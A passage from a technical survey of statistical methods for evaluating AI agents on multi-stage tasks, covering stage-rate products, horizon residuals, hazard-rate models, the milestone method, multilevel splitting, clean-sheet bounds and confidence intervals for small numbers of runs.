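The game study used checkpoint resets, so every run attempted all six stages and the published stage rates are calculated over all runs. The table covers the nine combinations of agent and route that had at least one full success.

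| Route | Agent | Limits | Product | Observed | Chance of as many successes after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Archives | Naive | 0–20% | 16% | 20% | 62% |
| | FSM | 30–60% | 42% | 50% | 33% |
| | Full | 0–20% | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| Irithyll | Naive | 0–20% | 7.7% | 20% | 13% |
| | FSM | 0–30% | 8.8% | 30% | 1.4% |
| | Full | 0–30% | 10.8% | 20% | 28% |
| Undead Parish | Full | 0–20% | 1.8% | 10% | 17% |
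| *Black Myth* | FSM | 0–50% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| | Full | 0–20% | 6% | 20% | 7% |

The observed full-run rate exceeds the product of the stage rates in all nine cases, so failures seem to cluster in the same runs. In five cases, the full-run rate equals its upper limit, the lowest stage rate, because every run that passed the hardest stage also passed all the others.

There are at least two possible reasons. The saved games may have been harder starting points than the positions agents reached unaided, so one failure made the next more likely. Or some runs may simply have gone better throughout. The FSM agent's results on *Black Myth* fit the second explanation better. Of its ten runs, five passed stage 2, five passed stage 5, and four passed both. All ten passed stages 3 and 4, so a harder starting position after stage 2 would have had to cause no failures until stage 5.

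Ten runs are too few to establish this for any one route. The last column shows what happens when the passes at each stage are shuffled at random among the ten runs, which keeps the number of passes per stage but removes any dependence between stages. On Grand Archives, shuffling gives the Naive agent at least two full successes 62% of the time. Only the FSM result on Irithyll would be unusual under shuffling, at 1.4%, but with nine comparisons, at least one result that extreme could occur by chance up to 12% of the time.

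The table is also biased towards high observed rates because it includes only combinations with at least one success. With ten runs, a single success gives a rate of 10%, which is higher than four of the nine products in the table. However, including the other nine combinations would hardly change the comparison. Seven have a stage that no run passed, so the product and the observed rate are both zero, and the other two have products of about 1% and no successes.

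Pooling all 18 combinations gives much stronger evidence. The products predict 13 full successes in total, and the agents had 23. Shuffling would produce a total that high less than once in 10,000 tries. Some dependence is very likely, but the total can't show which routes or agents it affects, or what causes it. For example, the same pattern could appear if the computer ran more slowly during some runs.

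Irithyll shows how much the full-run rate can depend on how failures are distributed across runs. FSM had the lowest mean stage rate (71.7%) but the highest full-run rate (30%). Its 17 failed stages fell in seven runs, an average of 2.4 per failed run. The Full agent had the highest mean (75.0%) and the highest product of stage rates, but its 15 failed stages were spread over eight runs, an average of 1.9 per failed run.

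### Comparing matched stage tests with full runs

Peng and colleagues want evaluators to make this kind of comparison before claiming that an agent has trouble with long tasks. Their method starts by dividing the task into stages with fixed pass conditions. The evaluator then tests the agent on each stage from a declared checkpoint, using the same model, prompts, tools and memory as in the full task. Multiplying the resulting rates gives an expected full-run rate, which the evaluator should calculate before starting the natural full runs. The *horizon residual* compares the two:

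$$\Gamma_H=\ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}.$$

In their example, a coding agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time when the repairs are tested separately. The expected full-run rate is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes all four in only 10% of full runs, the residual is 1.41, meaning it succeeds about a quarter as often as expected. A negative residual would mean it succeeds more often than expected.

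The chain rule splits the residual into one term per stage. If $q_k$ is the success rate from the checkpoint and $r_k$ the conditional rate in full runs, then

$$\Gamma_H=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{q_k}{r_k}.$$

The problem can start before the repair with the largest term. If the terms for the four repairs were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the third would stand out, but its failures could come from a sloppy second repair that passed its tests.

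The main finding of Peng and colleagues' position paper is that no study they reviewed carries out the full comparison. SWE-Milestone comes fairly close. On the scikit-learn codebase, one agent scored 93.2% when it started each milestone from a prepared copy and 21.1% when it worked continuously. The gap between these scores is not yet a residual, because nobody multiplied the separate scores along the sequence of dependent milestones.

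Even a large residual doesn't identify a cause. In SWE-Marathon, another benchmark, none of the 71 runs that compressed their conversation history succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have hurt those runs, or they may have needed it because they were already going badly. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only the history. Peng and colleagues cite one that varied the share of errors in an agent's earlier answers while keeping the format and the evaluated turn fixed. Agents were more accurate when their earlier answers contained fewer errors.

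A serious weakness of the method is that two reasonable choices of checkpoints could give residuals with opposite signs. Peng and colleagues accept this and recommend drawing a conclusion only if the sign is the same under every choice declared in advance. The residual is also undefined if no full run succeeds, which happened in half of the game study's combinations. The products in the game table aren't expected rates in this sense, because they come from the full runs themselves and not from matched tests.

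*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer. A language model had to calculate a sequence of digits, each from the previous digit and two listed numbers. The 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. In 800 runs of each, the model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right 697 times when the task ended there, but only 573 times when it continued to step 48.

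If the second half is as easy as the first when tested separately, the product baseline for 48 steps is (697/800)², or 76%. Zhao's published figures imply that at most 22% of the runs got all 48 steps right, so the residual is at least 1.2. Zhao later gave the model the second half as a new task with the correct starting digit, and the model's error rate fell to that of the short task.

In that experiment, the longer task lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 9.5 points. Making the lists in the prompt longer lowered it by 11.5 points and asking for more answers lowered it by 1.3, while an extra instruction used in the comparison seems to have raised it by 3.3. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop of 31.5 points on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps. These results show that a stage can be harder within a longer task even if its content is the same. But the experiment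 covered two small open models on one artificial task, so the size of the effect may be very different for agents that use tools.

### Deviation from a canonical path

Dependence can also develop gradually within a run. Lee (2026) studied this in *Capable but Unreliable*, using records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 language models attempted 108 office and software tasks three times each. Of the 2,286 model-task combinations with three runs, 515 had at least one success and one failure. Comparing runs within each combination holds the model and task fixed.

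For each task, Lee defined a *canonical path* as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by the same family of models. The order of the tools doesn't matter. A run's *adherence* is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the set. For example, if the canonical tools are A, B, C and D, and a run uses A, B, C and E, its adherence is 3/5.

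In the 488 combinations with enough data, adherence was 0.060 higher on average in successful runs than in failed ones (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. The gap developed late in the runs. On this measure, it was close to zero a tenth of the way through, 0.012 at the halfway point and 0.039 at the end. After a call to a tool outside the canonical set, the next call was 22.7 points more likely to be outside it too.

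Lee interprets this as causal, with small random deviations building on each other until the run fails, but the data also fit other explanations. A run that gets stuck for an unrelated reason never calls the tools needed for the final steps, so low adherence can result from failure. An agent that calls the same unhelpful tool five times in a row produces a streak of deviations even if the damage doesn't grow. Lee also acknowledges that an unobserved feature of a run could affect both adherence and success.

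An experiment could settle the matter by copying runs partway through and steering only some of the copies back to the canonical tools. Lee proposes this experiment but hasn't run it. The estimate that restarting the least adherent third of runs would raise their success rate by 8.8 points comes from a statistical model, not from actual restarts.

The better-supported finding is that deviations cluster. A step's chance of going wrong depends on what happened just before it, so the product baseline, which multiplies step success rates averaged over all runs, doesn't give the full-run success rate.

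### A constant failure rate

The simplest form of the product baseline gives every stage the same success rate p, so that a route of K stages has a full-run rate of $p^K$. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to tasks of different lengths. It measures length by the time a person needs. If every stage takes a person δ minutes, a task of t minutes has t/δ stages, and the agent's success rate is

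$$S(t)=p^{\,t/\delta}=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Here $T_{50}$ is the agent's *half-life*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The longest task on which the agent succeeds with probability q is

$$T_q=T_{50}\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The longest task an agent can complete with 80% success is 32% of its half-life, and for 99% success it is 1.4%. An agent with a half-life of one hour could therefore reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 52 seconds or less.

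Ord tested the model on METR's results for 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks. From this, the model predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated 80% success at 15 minutes. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. But other agents also reached 80% success only on shorter tasks than the model predicts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the task length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the length for 50%, while a constant failure rate would make it about three times shorter.

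The model fits people even less well. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant rate predicts 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks (Ord's paper mistakenly gives 6.25%), but people succeeded more than 20% of the time.

A *Weibull curve* allows the failure rate to change with task length:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

The parameter s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k < 1, and rises if k > 1. In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant-rate assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data found k below 1 for every model. k was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For the same half-life, a k below 1 gives lower success on short tasks and higher success on long ones than a constant rate does.

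Differences between tasks can make the measured failure rate fall over time even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. The kitchen robot had the same chance of passing every stage within a run, but that chance depended on the light. Its conditional stage rates would still rise from 70% to 84%, because runs in bad light tend to fail early. Ord mentioned this possibility for tasks in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao proved that the curves METR fits can't rule out this explanation. Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant failure rate, and a Weibull fit to the combined results gave k = 0.53, which indicates a falling failure rate.

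Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. Suppose a task of length t has difficulty Z, and each run succeeds with probability $e^{-Zt^k}$. Two independent runs both succeed with probability

$$e^{-2Zt^k}=e^{-Z(2^{1/k}t)^k}.$$

Averaged over tasks, the chance of two successes at length $t$ therefore equals the chance of one success at length $2^{1/k}t$. If failure rates are constant within tasks, this second length is $2t$. If it is shorter than $2t$, $k$ is above 1.

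Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no clear case of a falling failure rate within tasks. When the compared runs came from different batches, the results pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in the older data release and for three of five models in the newer one. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on and compared all pairs of runs, none of the ten strongest models in the newer release showed a clear rise.

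The method also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as those of a short one. Zhao's digit experiment shows that this can be false. When it is, the apparent rise in failure within a task may reflect that longer tasks are harder from the start. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that failure accelerates during long sequences of production decisions.

It is a strong assumption that all stages have the same success rate. *LEAD* (2026) compared two puzzles with many steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step for puzzles with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on larger puzzles a few had error rates above 50%. One step with an error rate that high more than halves the full-run rate, while dozens of easy steps may barely change it, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

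When a route's stage rates are known, an evaluator can multiply them to predict the full-run rate. If the rates differ, using their average for every stage makes the prediction too high, because the product for a given average is largest when all the rates are equal. The Naive agent on Grand Archives and the FSM agent on *Black Myth* both averaged 83.3% per stage. Six stages at that rate would give 33%, but the actual stage rates multiply to 16% for the Naive agent and 25% for the FSM agent.

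## Estimating rare full-run success from stages tested separately

An agent that completes a route once in 250 runs will usually fail all of its first ten. The evaluator then knows the full-run success rate is low, but not whether it is nearer 5% or 0.01%. If the agent passes each stage fairly often, the evaluator can instead test the stages separately and multiply their success rates. This can give an estimate from a few tests, but only if each stage is as hard in a separate test as it is in a full run.

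### The milestone method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues introduced this *milestone method* in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested whether language-model agents could complete dangerous tasks, on which full successes are rare. They divided a task into ordered stages and ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each stage. A person had solved the earlier stages, so the agent could attempt the fourth stage even if it had never passed the first three.

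For the kitchen robot, a test of pouring would start with an open, upright bottle and an empty glass on the table. The probability of passing stage k from its prepared start is $p_k$. The estimated full-run success rate is the product of the observed stage rates. By the chain rule, the product of the $p_k$ equals the true full-run success rate if every successful run passes all the stages in order and each $p_k$ equals the probability that a full run passes stage k after passing the earlier stages.

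The method can give very low estimates from few tests. On one four-stage task, two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 failed all ten tests at every stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phuong and colleagues concluded, with 97.5% probability, that the chance of completing the task in one run was below one in 2,700. They assumed at the start that all success rates were equally plausible. Reaching a similar limit directly would take about 10,000 full runs without a success.

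### Why the product is more precise

Suppose the evaluator runs n independent tests of each stage. The observed rate $\hat p_k$ has variance $p_k(1-p_k)/n$, so its relative error $e_k=(\hat p_k-p_k)/p_k$ has variance $(1-p_k)/(np_k)$. If F is the true full-run rate, the estimate is

$$\hat F=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\hat p_k=F\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1+e_k)\approx F\Big(1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k\Big).$$

The last step drops products of two or more errors, which are small if the errors themselves are small. Since the errors are independent, their variances add:

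$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat F)\approx F^2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1-p_k}{np_k}.$$

If the true full-run success rate is F, the rate measured over n full runs has variance F(1−F)/n. With six stages that each succeed 80% of the time, F is 0.8⁶, or 26.2%. Estimating F by multiplying the stage success rates measured in ten tests per stage gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 14 for ten full runs.

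Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, use this formula to argue that the product never has a larger variance than the rate over n full runs. They treat the approximation as exact, but their conclusion is correct. With $x_k=(1-p_k)/p_k$, the exact variances are

$$F^2\Big[\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Big(1+\frac{x_k}{n}\Big)-1\Big]\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{F^2}{n}\Big[\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1+x_k)-1\Big]$$

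for the product and for the full runs. If we multiply out the brackets, both contain the same terms, but the first divides each term by n at least once and the second divides each by n exactly once.

The advantage is much larger when success is rare. The table uses the exact formula:

| | Six stages at 80% | Six stages at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| True full-run rate | 26.2% | 0.41% |
| Standard error, ten full runs | 13.9 points | 2.02 points |
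| Standard error, ten tests per stage | 10.5 points | 0.47 points |
| Chance of an estimate of zero, ten full runs | 4.8% | 96.0% |
| Chance of an estimate of zero, ten tests per stage | almost none | 3.6% |

If each stage succeeds 40% of the time, there is a 96% chance that ten full runs all fail, and a 96% chance that the stage tests give an estimate above zero. The standard error of that estimate is still larger than the full-run success rate, so the evaluator can conclude that the rate is probably below a few per cent, but can't tell whether it is 0.2% or 0.8%.

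Peng and colleagues use the same sum to calculate the uncertainty of the horizon residual, the logarithm of the expected full-run rate divided by the observed one. If $m_k$ is the number of tests of stage k and n the number of full runs, the variance of the residual is approximately

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1-p_k}{m_kp_k}+\frac{1-F}{nF}.$$

Their example had four repairs at 80% each and a full-run rate of 10%, which gave a residual of 1.41. With ten tests per repair and ten full runs, the variance would be 0.1 from the repair tests plus 0.9 from the full runs. The standard error would then be 1.0, so the residual could easily be due to chance, and more stage tests would hardly help. The formula also assumes that all the tests are independent. Peng and colleagues warn that it usually understates the uncertainty when stage tests and full runs share tasks.

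### The cost in stage tests

Comparing ten full runs with ten tests per stage favors the separate tests, because they use more stage attempts. Testing each of six stages ten times takes 60 attempts, while a full run that ends at its first failure takes only 3.7 on average if each stage has an 80% success rate. The evaluator could therefore make about 16 full runs with 60 attempts. The standard error of the success rate estimated from those runs would be 10.9 percentage points, almost the same as the 10.5 from separate tests.

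At 40% per stage, a full run includes only 1.7 stage attempts on average, so 60 attempts are enough for 36 full runs. The success rate estimated from those runs has a standard error of 1.1 points, more than twice that of the estimate from separate tests, and there is an 86% chance that all 36 runs fail. Separate tests are worth running mainly when full success is rare. When it is fairly common, full runs give about as precise an estimate and don't depend on the prepared starts being realistic.

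These figures assume that every stage attempt takes the same time and effort and that preparing the starts takes none. In practice, someone has to build each start, and on a physical robot someone has to set it up again for every test. Attempts that run into a time limit may also take longer than successful ones.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more likely steps. This statistical method dates from the 1950s, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015). The evaluator defines a series of levels on the way to the rare event, starts many simulations, copies the ones that reach the first level, continues the copies towards the second, and so on. Multiplying the shares that get from each level to the next gives the estimate. *Unbiased simulation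 of rare events in continuous time* (2021) notes that this estimate is correct on average and that, with well-chosen levels, the method can be much more efficient than starting every simulation from the beginning.

Splitting and the milestone method use the same product but start the later tests from different states. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes fixed-level splitting, which saves the simulator's full state whenever a simulation reaches a level. Later simulations continue from these saved states, so they start from states that earlier simulations reached. A person who builds a prepared start may choose a state that the agent would rarely or never reach.

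According to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015), the variance of a splitting estimate for a given number of levels is lowest when all the levels are equally hard to pass. As the route is divided into more equally hard levels, the variance approaches $-F^2\ln F/n$. For a full-run rate $F$ of 0.41% and $n = 10$ tests per stage, the standard error is then 0.30 percentage points. The approximate formula gives 0.39 points for six equal stages, so dividing the route further would reduce the error only slightly.

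Testing stages separately can lose most of its benefit when their success rates are unequal. Suppose five stages have a 90% success rate and the sixth has 0.7%, so that the full-run rate is again 0.41%. The standard error with ten tests per stage is then 1.6 points, not far below the 2.0 points for ten full runs. Success at the hard stage is nearly as rare as full success, and testing the easy stages doesn't help to measure it. Adaptive versions of splitting avoid this problem by choosing the levels during the simulation, but an evaluator whose stages come from the task itself often can't do that.

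Researchers have begun to apply these methods to rare behaviour in language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses *subset simulation*, a method related to splitting that explores each level with a random walk. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive splitting to a model's internal activations and gets fewer estimates of exactly zero.

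### A comparison with 100 full runs

Højmark and colleagues checked the milestone method on ten tasks that were easy enough for them to measure full-run success directly. Each task had two to eight stages, such as fixing a program and using its output in a calculation. The agents used GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 and had to submit an answer at the end of each stage. The researchers ran each task in full 100 times and tested each stage 100 times.

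They started each test of a later stage from a randomly chosen successful attempt at the previous stage, not from a hand-built start. The agent continued from that attempt's transcript with the same number of messages left. This is close to multilevel splitting.

They then scored the full runs in two ways. The strict rule required the agent to submit every correct answer in the prescribed order. The lenient rule required only a correct final answer.

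| Task | Stages | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Full runs, strict | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging | 2 | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% |
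| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% |

The estimates agreed well with the strict results. They averaged 44.4% across the ten tasks, compared with 46.1% for the full runs, and only one full-run rate was outside its 97.5% interval. That difference may be due to chance, because it depends on a single success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of at least one success in 100 runs would still be 26%.

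When only the final answer counted, the full-run average rose to 58.2%, and seven of the ten rates were above the upper limits of their estimates. Two of the seven, marathon pace and Collatz sequence, exceeded those limits by less than the standard error of the full-run rate. Others were far too high to be chance. In the scavenger hunt, 79 runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 had all the intermediate answers right and in order. The other 33 succeeded in a way that the milestone method doesn't count.

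The multiplication worked, but the estimates were inaccurate because they covered only successes by the prescribed route. An agent could also succeed by doing the steps in a different order, skipping one, or solving one without submitting the intermediate answer. Højmark and colleagues give crosswords as an example of a task with no fixed order, and note that a programmer debugging a large codebase can often choose which problem to solve first. They deliberately picked tasks in which each stage depended on the last, so the error may be larger on more open-ended tasks.

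This error is dangerous in a risk assessment because it makes an agent look less capable than it is. An evaluator can reduce the error by using only stages that every solution must pass. For example, a robot must open a bottle before pouring from it, but it could put the glass in place before or after opening the bottle.

### What failures at every stage can rule out

An agent that fails every test at every stage has an estimated full-run success rate of zero. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a record a *clean sheet*. They calculate how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt.

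The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Under *full reset*, every failure sends it back to the first stage. Under *full retention*, it keeps the stages it has passed and repeats only the current one.

Take the Gemini record, with four stages and ten failures at each. The first step is to find which success rates are compatible with it. If all four stages have the same rate p, the chance of 40 failures is $(1-p)^{40}$. For 97.5% confidence, we keep every p for which this chance is at least 2.5%, which gives

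$$p\le 1-0.025^{1/40}\approx 8.8\%.$$

Unequal rates are also compatible if they give the record at least a 2.5% chance.

Under full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row. Within B attempts, such a sequence can end in B − 3 places, each with probability at most $p^4$, or 0.006%. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most $(B-3)p^4$, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. This bound is slightly too cautious. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used a computer search over all compatible rates to prove that the chance stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts. At 186, some compatible rates give a chance above 1%.

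Under full retention, the agent needs four successes anywhere among its B attempts. With p = 8.8%, the binomial formula gives a 0.8% chance of that in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same forty failures therefore cover 185 attempts under full reset but only 10 under full retention, fewer than three per stage.

More tests help much more under full reset. The table gives the number of attempts covered at the same risk and confidence, using the simple bound for full reset:

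| Stages | Failures per stage | Full reset | Full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the number of failures roughly halves the highest compatible $p$. This divides $p^4$ by up to 16, so the agent can have many more attempts under full reset, but only about twice as many under full retention.

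Many tasks fall between full reset and full retention, with progress saved at certain points. If a four-stage task saves progress after the second stage, a failure sets the agent back at most two stages. When success is rare at every stage, covering 16 times as many attempts takes about twice as many tests under full reset, four times as many with this one save point, and 16 times as many under full retention. To keep the risk below 0.01% over a million attempts at a four-stage task, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

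Which rule is realistic depends on the task. A kitchen robot that breaks the bottle has to start again with a new one. An agent that has stolen a password usually keeps it when its next step fails, so full retention may be more realistic for a cyberattack. If an evaluator isn't sure, the retention figure is the better choice because it is more cautious.

An attempt at a single stage is different from a full run. Under full reset, the Gemini record covers 166 full runs, each ending at its first failure or at the end of the route.

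### Shared causes

These results depend on the *transport assumption* of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues. It holds if, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing its next stage is never higher than that stage's success rate from the prepared start. The stage tests can't check this because none of them takes place in the middle of a real attempt. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip a stage or find another route, but in many of Højmark and colleagues' tasks it could.

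The prediction can be wrong even if the assumption holds on average. Suppose a task has two stages and full retention, and the agent makes two attempts. A hidden condition is favourable with probability r and stays the same for both attempts, which succeed if it is favourable and fail otherwise. Separate tests, each under fresh conditions, show a success rate of r at both stages, so the predicted chance of completing the task is r². The true chance is r, because an agent that passes the first stage is certain to pass the second. If r is 10%, the predicted chance is 1% and the true chance is 10%.

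The kitchen light is a milder version of this, since it makes every stage easier or harder together. The stages of a language-model agent's run might share a similar cause if the agent sometimes chooses a good plan at the start and follows it throughout.

Engineers who test complex systems part by part have the same problem. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (2020), Bishop and Povyakalo used tests in which no component failed to derive an upper limit on how often a software-based system fails, without assuming that components fail independently. In *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022), they showed how to divide a fixed number of tests among the components to get the lowest limit.

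Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that a full run succeeds only if the agent passes every stage, just as a system with backups fails only if every component fails. If the component failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the components separately gives no advantage over testing the whole system. With N tests and no failures, the upper limit on the system's failure probability is ln(1/α)/N, where α is 2.5% for 97.5% confidence.

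For the forty tests in the Gemini record, this limit is 3.69/40, or 9.2% for a single full run. With the transport assumption, the limit is 0.006%, about 1,500 times lower. Nearly all of the result's apparent strength therefore comes from the assumption rather than the forty failures.

### Prepared starts and reached states

A prepared start can be easier or harder than the state the agent would reach in a successful run. It may be tidier than anything the agent would produce, or reveal part of the solution. But the agent may also have to work out what someone else did. Peng and colleagues add that the starts for different stages may not fit together. For example, an agent might pass the first stage of a database change with a good design, while the prepared start for the second stage assumes a different one, so the two tests could not be consecutive parts of a single run.

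The navigation agent of Shu and colleagues and the coding agents in the ChainSWE benchmark both did better from prepared starts than when they continued from their own work. In ChainSWE, however, part of the gap is irrelevant to full-run success, because the success rate for continuous work includes bugs that came after a failed fix. A run with a failed fix can't succeed as a whole.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when each fix started from corrected code, and in 17.0% when they continued from their own code. The first figure is in effect the milestone method's prediction of the second, because it requires success in every separate test of the chain. The prediction is only slightly too high, with a horizon residual of 0.16.

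Their results for three-bug chains help explain this. Agents working continuously fixed the second bug in about 35% of chains and the third in about 22%, averaged over the seven models. About 17% of chains succeeded completely, so agents that had fixed the first two bugs must have fixed the third roughly half the time or more. When agents started from corrected code, they fixed the third bug 65% of the time. The true gap for this stage is therefore much smaller than comparing 65% with 22% suggests.

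Passing a stage doesn't guarantee a good start for the next one. In one chain, the reference fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report, so a later test failed. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more gradual problem, in which agents working continuously kept adding features but also broke existing ones, and faults built up faster than the agents could fix them. A test that starts from a clean copy of the code doesn't include this damage.

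Starting tests of later stages from states the agent itself reached avoids some of these problems. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) did this with simulated household tasks to compare two versions of a language model, one trained on demonstrations and the other also trained by reinforcement learning. One version worked on a task until it was two actions from success. The software then recreated that state by replaying the recorded actions, checked that it matched the original, and let each version continue from an identical copy.

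The reinforcement-trained version reached states within two actions of success about six times as often, and was also better at finishing from the same state. An evaluator who compared the two versions only from prepared starts would have missed the difference in how often they reached these states. Liu and Qian also measured how well each version finished from separately chosen states that neither had reached. Together with how often each version got within two actions of success, these finishing rates predicted most of how reaching and finishing combined. This works only if, for each type of task, the chosen states are about as hard as the reached ones. Earlier history can make little difference when only two actions are left, so the same approach may do worse on long stages.

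Starting second-stage tests from states the agent reached in the first stage also preserves some of the causes that affect success in both. If an agent passes the first stage because it chose a good plan, and the saved transcript contains that plan, the second-stage tests start with the same advantage. A saved transcript can't preserve outside conditions, such as the lighting in a room or the load on a server.

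The disadvantage is that there may be few reached states to start from. If only three attempts pass the first stage, all 100 tests of the second stage start from those three states, and one unusually bad state affects about a third of the tests. The variance formula treats the tests as independent, so it makes the result look too precise. If no attempt passes the first stage, the evaluator must either stop there or use a prepared start.

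## What ten full runs can and cannot show

Separate stage tests help when full success is too rare to observe, but more often an evaluator has about ten full runs, a few of them successful. Ten runs can show that an agent is able to complete a route, and they can rule out very high or very low success rates. They can reliably distinguish two agents only if the agents' success rates are very far apart.

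### Intervals for a single success rate

The usual 95% interval is the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Ten runs are too few for this approximation. If an agent's true success rate is 10%, the interval contains that rate only 65% of the time, mainly because all ten runs fail in 35% of experiments, and the interval then contains only 0%.

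The problem shrinks only slowly as runs are added. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated evaluations with true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Even with 100 results per evaluation, the usual interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also did badly. If all ten runs failed, for example, every resample also contains ten failures.

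The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution directly. If X is the number of successes in n runs and the evaluator observed s of them, the limits l and u satisfy

$$\Pr(X\ge s\mid p=l)=0.025,\qquad \Pr(X\le s\mid p=u)=0.025.$$

For two successes in ten, the upper limit is 56%, because an agent with that true rate would get two or fewer successes in 2.5% of ten-run experiments. If s is 0, the lower limit is 0%, and if s is n, the upper limit is 100%. Statisticians call this interval exact because it covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. It usually covers the true rate more often than that, so it is wider than necessary.

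The *Wilson interval* keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error differently. It includes every rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error for p itself, not for the observed rate. With z = 1.96, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

A *Bayesian interval* comes from a probability distribution of success rates, like those the Toyota study plots. With a uniform prior, which assumes at the start that all rates are equally plausible, the distribution after s successes in n runs is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s. The interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end.

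| Result | Usual interval | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 31% | 0 to 28% | 0.2 to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | −5 to 45% | 3 to 56% | 6 to 51% | 6 to 52% |
| 5 of 10 | 19 to 81% | 19 to 81% | 24 to 76% | 23 to 77% |
| 10 of 10 | 100 to 100% | 69 to 100% | 72 to 100% | 72 to 99.8% |
| 12 of 12 | 100 to 100% | 74 to 100% | 76 to 100% | 75 to 99.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because both are shorter than Clopper–Pearson and contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average. For particular rates, though, their coverage can fall below 95%. With ten runs and a true rate of 10%, both contain the true rate 93% of the time, compared with 98.7% for Clopper–Pearson. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice if someone will rely on the guarantee of at least 95% coverage, as in a safety claim.

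The number of runs matters much more than the choice of method. Whichever method is used, an agent that finished five of ten runs might have a true success rate of 25% or 75%.

### When every run fails or every run succeeds

When no run succeeds, evaluators can use a simple approximation to the upper limit, the *rule of three*. It starts, like the limit for stage tests that all fail, from the chance $(1-p)^n$ of n failures in a row, and sets this to 5% for 95% confidence:

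$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

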